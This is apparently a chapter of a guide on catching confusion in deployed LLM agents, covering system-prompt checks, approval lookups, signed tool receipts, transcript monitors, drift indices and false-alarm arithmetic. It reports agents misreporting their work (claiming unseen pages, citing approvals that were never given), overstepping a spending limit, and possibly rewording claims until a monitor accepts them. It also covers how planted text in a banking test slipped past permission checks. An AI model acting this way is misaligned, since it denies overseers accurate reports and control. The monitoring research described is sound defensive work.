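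## Warning signs in transcripts and software, and what an alarm is worth

A team that rents access to a model can't see the model's internal activity, but it can read everything that passes through the harness, including the exact text of each request, the account behind each message and the result of each tool call. Some of this information never reaches the model, so a simple program can catch mistakes that the agent can't notice.

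### Comparing the agent with the records

An operator can start by having a program compare each request's system prompt with a stored copy just before sending it, and block the request if the two differ. Even comparing their lengths would have exposed the fault behind the "Paul" agent, whose prompt shrank by 38% on the second turn. The check catches identity confusion and lost limits when a missing prompt causes them. It takes almost no time, though someone has to update the stored copy whenever the prompt changes.

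But the check can't show whether the model follows its prompt. Tansy's prompt still contained the £200 limit on Wednesday, so the check wouldn't have stopped the bad order. The check also misses text that disappears after the request is sent, such as the reasoning that Anthropic's servers deleted in March 2026.

To catch source confusion, the harness can require evidence for any approval the agent cites. For an order above £200, Tansy would have to give the number of the message in which Ruth approved it, and the harness would look that message up in its log. No such message existed on Wednesday, so the harness would have blocked the order. The lookup takes little compute, but Ruth would have to give every approval through a channel that the harness logs, so a yes over the phone wouldn't count.

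The log needs to record who sent each message, because a user tag doesn't prove that the user sent it. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In every one, the harness inserted the model-written summary as a user message. They then tested software that reads the latest user message to determine what a banking agent may do. The user had named a payee, and a notice that the agent read gave a different account number. When the user asked the agent to pay the rent, permissions based on the summary allowed a payment to the account in the notice in 91% of cases when one model wrote the permissions and 59% when another did. Permissions based on the user's own words never allowed it. The words "Go-ahead given" could be mistaken for Ruth's approval in the same way.

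To fix this, Fei and colleagues had the harness attach a code that the agent can't forge to each user message when it arrives, and keep those messages word for word through compaction. The agent still works from the summary, but the permission check uses only the original messages. It also counts them, so a later cancellation can't go missing. In 40 runs with planted text, no attacker's action succeeded. Keeping the source of an approval in a separate field also helps because summaries tend to drop words such as "unverified". When they do, monitors approve risky actions far more often, as Hu (2026) found in *Silence Is Endorsement*.

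A genuine message may not authorize the action. If Ruth had written "go ahead with Holt" about an order of seed trays, the message number would match and the onion order would pass the check.

Comparing what the agent says it did with what the tools recorded can reveal prior-statement errors. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, had the harness write a signed receipt for every tool call and check the agent's report against the receipts. If Tansy mentioned "my email on Tuesday", the harness would find no receipt for it. The method caught 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened and 91.3% of false claims that a search had found nothing. It added about 12 milliseconds per response. Basu tested it on 1,800 constructed examples and inserted errors in 1,200 of them, but real errors may be subtler. The receipts can't expose wrong data from a tool or a slightly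 misleading paraphrase.

Receipts can also confirm a real action that rests on a false belief. In one case from *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, an agent reported seeing a reservation page it had never captured. It then created two real calendar events for the flights and gave their status as "confirmed". A receipt would show that the agent created the events, but to catch the mistake, the harness would have to check the claim about the reservation page before the agent acted on it.

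The harness can guard against audience confusion by having the agent name its intended readers and compare them with the delivery list just before sending. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a similar check in *auto mode*, where a monitor approves the agent's actions in place of the user. Before the agent uploads code, the monitor checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. Such a check takes little work beyond keeping the lists current.

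An agent can send an approved recipient content that the recipient shouldn't get. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants an external auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a report file. Each step passes its own check, but together the steps send what the user had ruled out.

Some identity confusion leaves no trace in the records, so the operator has to question the agent. The harness can ask a temporary copy of the session who it is and whom it is writing to. In the "Paul" experiments, a similar question identified agents that had seemed to recover but were still confused. Asking before every message would roughly double the number of model calls, so an operator might ask only after compactions and before important actions. This check can miss confusion because an agent can answer correctly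 and still act in the wrong role a moment later.

Questions about taste or feelings make a poor alarm, since the judge models that Ding and colleagues used disagreed on whether Claude Sonnet 5 had drifted. But the harness can look up the answer to a question like "Who approved this order?" without a judge model.

### Monitors that read the transcript

A monitor can also read the transcript for signs that something is wrong. The best evidence from daily use comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Before each risky action, a model gives a quick yes or no on whether to block it. If the answer is yes, the model reads the same text again and reasons before deciding. It receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so the agent can't talk it into approving something. Tansy's "go ahead" would not reach such a monitor unless a harness resent it in a summary under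 the user tag. But because the monitor doesn't see tool results, it can't tell whether a detail the user never mentioned came from a tool or was made up by the agent.

Anthropic tested the monitor on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The full process missed 17% of the 52 cases, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but treated "approval-shaped evidence", such as a general request to clean up, as permission for the specific act. A monitor can therefore misjudge permission in much the same way as the agent.

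Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, tried to predict whether a whole run would fail. They collected 2,183 runs in which agents carried out tasks on websites. They took one set of measures from the log, such as repeated actions and error messages. For the other set, they asked the agent ten times at each step what it intended to do and compared the answers. In one run, the agent had to set a due date in January 2030 and kept clicking the button for the previous month. Two steps later, its ten answers named seven different things to click next.

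The table puts these results next to those from constructed and simulated tests.

| Monitor | Tested on | Problems caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, quick answer only | Real coding actions | 93% | 8.5% of actions |
| Anthropic, full process | Real coding actions | 83% | 0.4% of actions |
| Pan and colleagues, strict setting | Real agents on web tasks | 20% of failing runs | At most 5% of successful runs |
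| Pan and colleagues, loose setting | Real agents on web tasks | 41% of failing runs | At most 20% of successful runs |
| Basu | Constructed reports | 91% | 4% of correct reports |
| Agent Stability Index | Simulated agents | Not reported | Not reported |

None of these tests measured role confusion directly. The rates also aren't directly comparable, since a successful run contains many actions and each one is a chance for a false alarm. A method that used the model's token probabilities did about as well as Pan and colleagues' monitor on the same runs, so an operator without access to those probabilities may not lose much.

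How people label a monitor's training data greatly affects how often it stops successful runs. When Pan and colleagues labelled every step of a failed run as a warning sign, their monitors stopped about 90% of successful runs at the default threshold. When they labelled only the steps from the first uncorrected error onward, the figure fell to about 28%. In Tansy's case, the first, cruder method would label Monday's reasonable request for a price a warning sign because the week ended in a bad order.

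The last row of the table comes from *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026). Its index combines 12 measures, including which tools an agent picks and how long its answers are, over windows of 50 interactions. The alarm sounds when the index stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row. In 847 simulated workflows, a milder decline became detectable after a median of 73 interactions. Because Rath simulated the agents' behavior, that median reflects the simulation's assumptions rather than how long real agents last.

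Those assumptions also fit poorly with the real sessions that Ding and colleagues studied. The simulated decline speeds up over time, whereas the shift in the real sessions was present at the first measurement and then shrank slightly. The index uses an agent's first 20 interactions as its baseline, so a change that early would become part of the baseline and might never trigger the alarm.

### A thousand false alarms for nine real ones

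Confusion is probably rare, and this limits what any alarm can tell an operator. Suppose a company's agents send 100,000 messages a day, 10 of them confused, and a monitor catches 90% of the confused ones. If it also flags 1% of the normal messages, the company gets 9 real alarms and about 1,000 false ones. The general formula is:

share of alarms that are real = p × d ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of messages that are confused, d is the share of those the monitor catches, and f is the false-alarm rate.

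| False-alarm rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 9 | 10 | 47% |

If a person needs three minutes to check each alarm, the alarms in the top row take 50 hours of work a day and those in the bottom row take one. Raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% would add only one real alarm, so this company would benefit much more from a lower false-alarm rate.

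If Anthropic's full process had the same detection and false-alarm rates on these messages, it would catch about 8 of the 10 and wrongly flag 400. That is too many for a person to review but tolerable if the agent can respond to most alarms itself.

A tester would also need about 30,000 normal messages without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is as low as 0.01%. Basu's benchmark has 600 error-free examples, so even a perfect score on them would show only that the rate was below about 0.5%. Exact comparisons have an advantage here, since a request either contains the intended system prompt or doesn't.

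### What a second check adds

Holding a message only when two checks both flag it can reduce false alarms. How much this helps depends on whether the checks make the same mistakes. The table assumes each check alone catches 90% of confused messages and flags 1% of normal ones.

| Second check | Confused messages held | Normal messages held |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 1,000 |
| Errors independent of the first check's | 8.1 | 10 |
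| Same verdict as the first on half the messages, independent on the rest | 8.6 | 505 |
| Always the same verdict as the first | 9 | 1,000 |

If the two checks make independent errors, holding a message only when both flag it cuts false alarms by a factor of 100 but misses about one more confused message a day. Most of that benefit disappears if the checks agree automatically on even half of the messages. The operator could instead hold a message when either check flags it. With independent errors, this would catch 9.9 of the 10 confused messages but wrongly hold about 2,000 normal ones.

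Anthropic's second reading cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it uses the same text as the quick answer, so it can't recover evidence missing from that text. If the text contains a summary that looks like a user message, the monitor may treat it as a real one in both readings. A lookup in the message log uses different evidence, so its errors should overlap less with the monitor's.

Even a human reviewer's errors may not be independent of a monitor's. In the 2026 auto mode study, Anthropic gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one of each tester's permission prompts with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 143 of these commands (13.6%), and the monitor caught 937 (89%). If their errors were independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the monitor missed, but they caught 6, which raised the combined total from 937 to 943.

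Anthropic makes the monitor. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and people with more at stake might do better. Still, the result is a strong argument against relying on people to catch what the software misses.

### What to do with an alarm

The harness should usually hold the message first, because a delay is easier to undo than a payment. A hold at 8:01 on Wednesday morning would do Ruth almost no harm, since Holt's price was good until that night, but a hold five minutes before midnight might lose her the offer.

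When auto mode blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and can look for a safer way to continue, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software escalates to a person, or ends the process if nobody is available.

Retrying is riskier when the agent is confused about who said what. Tansy might reword its claim about Ruth's approval until the monitor accepted it. Before a purchase, the harness should therefore wait for an actual message of approval from Ruth, whatever Tansy says.

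If the system prompt is missing, the operator should restore it and have the agent write the reply again. In the "Paul" experiments, restoring the prompt worked much more reliably than contradicting the agent. The harness should also delete the confused reply from the history to avoid self-conditioning.

A restart makes sense when the context contains a false statement that the agent might keep relying on even after a correction. The harness should rebuild the new context from its own log, not from the agent's notes or summary. The agent will lose some useful details, which is a serious drawback when the alarm may be false.

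Asking a person for approval works best when it is rare. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Yet users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they don't accept everything automatically.

The question should also show the person what would happen if they approve. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* argues that an approval prompt should show the combined effect of the agent's actions and compare it with the user's original instructions. Ruth might read: "Tansy wants to pay Holt £260 and cites your approval. The log has no reply from you." She has an advantage over the paid testers because she knows whether she approved the order.

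### Reminders on a schedule or on an alarm

A milder response is to remind the agent of its role. In their September 2026 study of simulated students, Leins and colleagues also tested whether an alarm is a good way to time these reminders. Across 1,200 conversations, some agents got a reminder after turns 8, 16 and 24. Others got one whenever their symptom score, on the 54-point scale, had moved at least about 4.3 points from its level at turn 4. All groups started with average scores between 26 and 28. The table shows the final averages, where a higher score means that the agents kept more of their assigned character.

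| Reminder | On a schedule | On an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Two sentences pointing to the system prompt | 10.9 | 10.6 |
| The full persona description | 13.2 | 12.9 |
| Instructions about the behavior that had slipped | Not tested | 18.9 |

Without reminders, the average fell to 7.6. Timing the reminders by an alarm brought no clear overall benefit and didn't use fewer of them. The typical agent on an alarm got four or five of the fixed reminders, compared with three on the schedule. This kind of alarm can sound only after the agent has drifted, and a different threshold might have worked better.

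The reminder's content mattered more. Tailored instructions did best by a wide margin, but the same 18-item scale guided the instructions and produced the final score, so the agents may partly have learned to do well on that scale. The instructions also targeted each agent's own behavior at turn 4, so if an agent had played its role badly from the start, they would have preserved the mistake.

Each reminder was in the context for only one reply, and its effect wore off quickly. With the full description, scores rose by an average of 0.8 points over stretches that included a reminder and fell by an average of 5.2 points over stretches without one, although the second figure includes the early decline before any reminders. A shop can deal with this without an alarm by having the harness insert a fresh reminder before every purchase.

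### Before the message leaves, or afterwards

A check can prevent harm only if the harness waits for its result. The table shows the earliest point at which each check can act.

| Check | Earliest point at which it can act |
|---|---|
| System prompt | Before the model writes anything |
| Cited approval | Before the purchase |
| Recipient | Before delivery |
| Monitor on single actions | Before each action |
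| Questions to a copied session | Before a message, if the harness waits for the extra call |
| Claimed action against tool records | Before the report reaches the user, but after the action |
| Failure score for a whole run | After the first serious error |
| Drift index | After dozens of interactions |

The record of tool calls can stop Tansy from telling Ruth that it cancelled an order when it didn't, but it can't cancel the order. Pan and colleagues counted a failing run as caught only if their monitor stopped it at or after its first uncorrected error, so their method is meant to limit damage that has already begun. A drift index is even slower. It might show Ruth that Tansy has been behaving oddly since Monday and give her good reason to review the week's messages, but by then Mr Petrie may already have read the one about Holt's lowest price.
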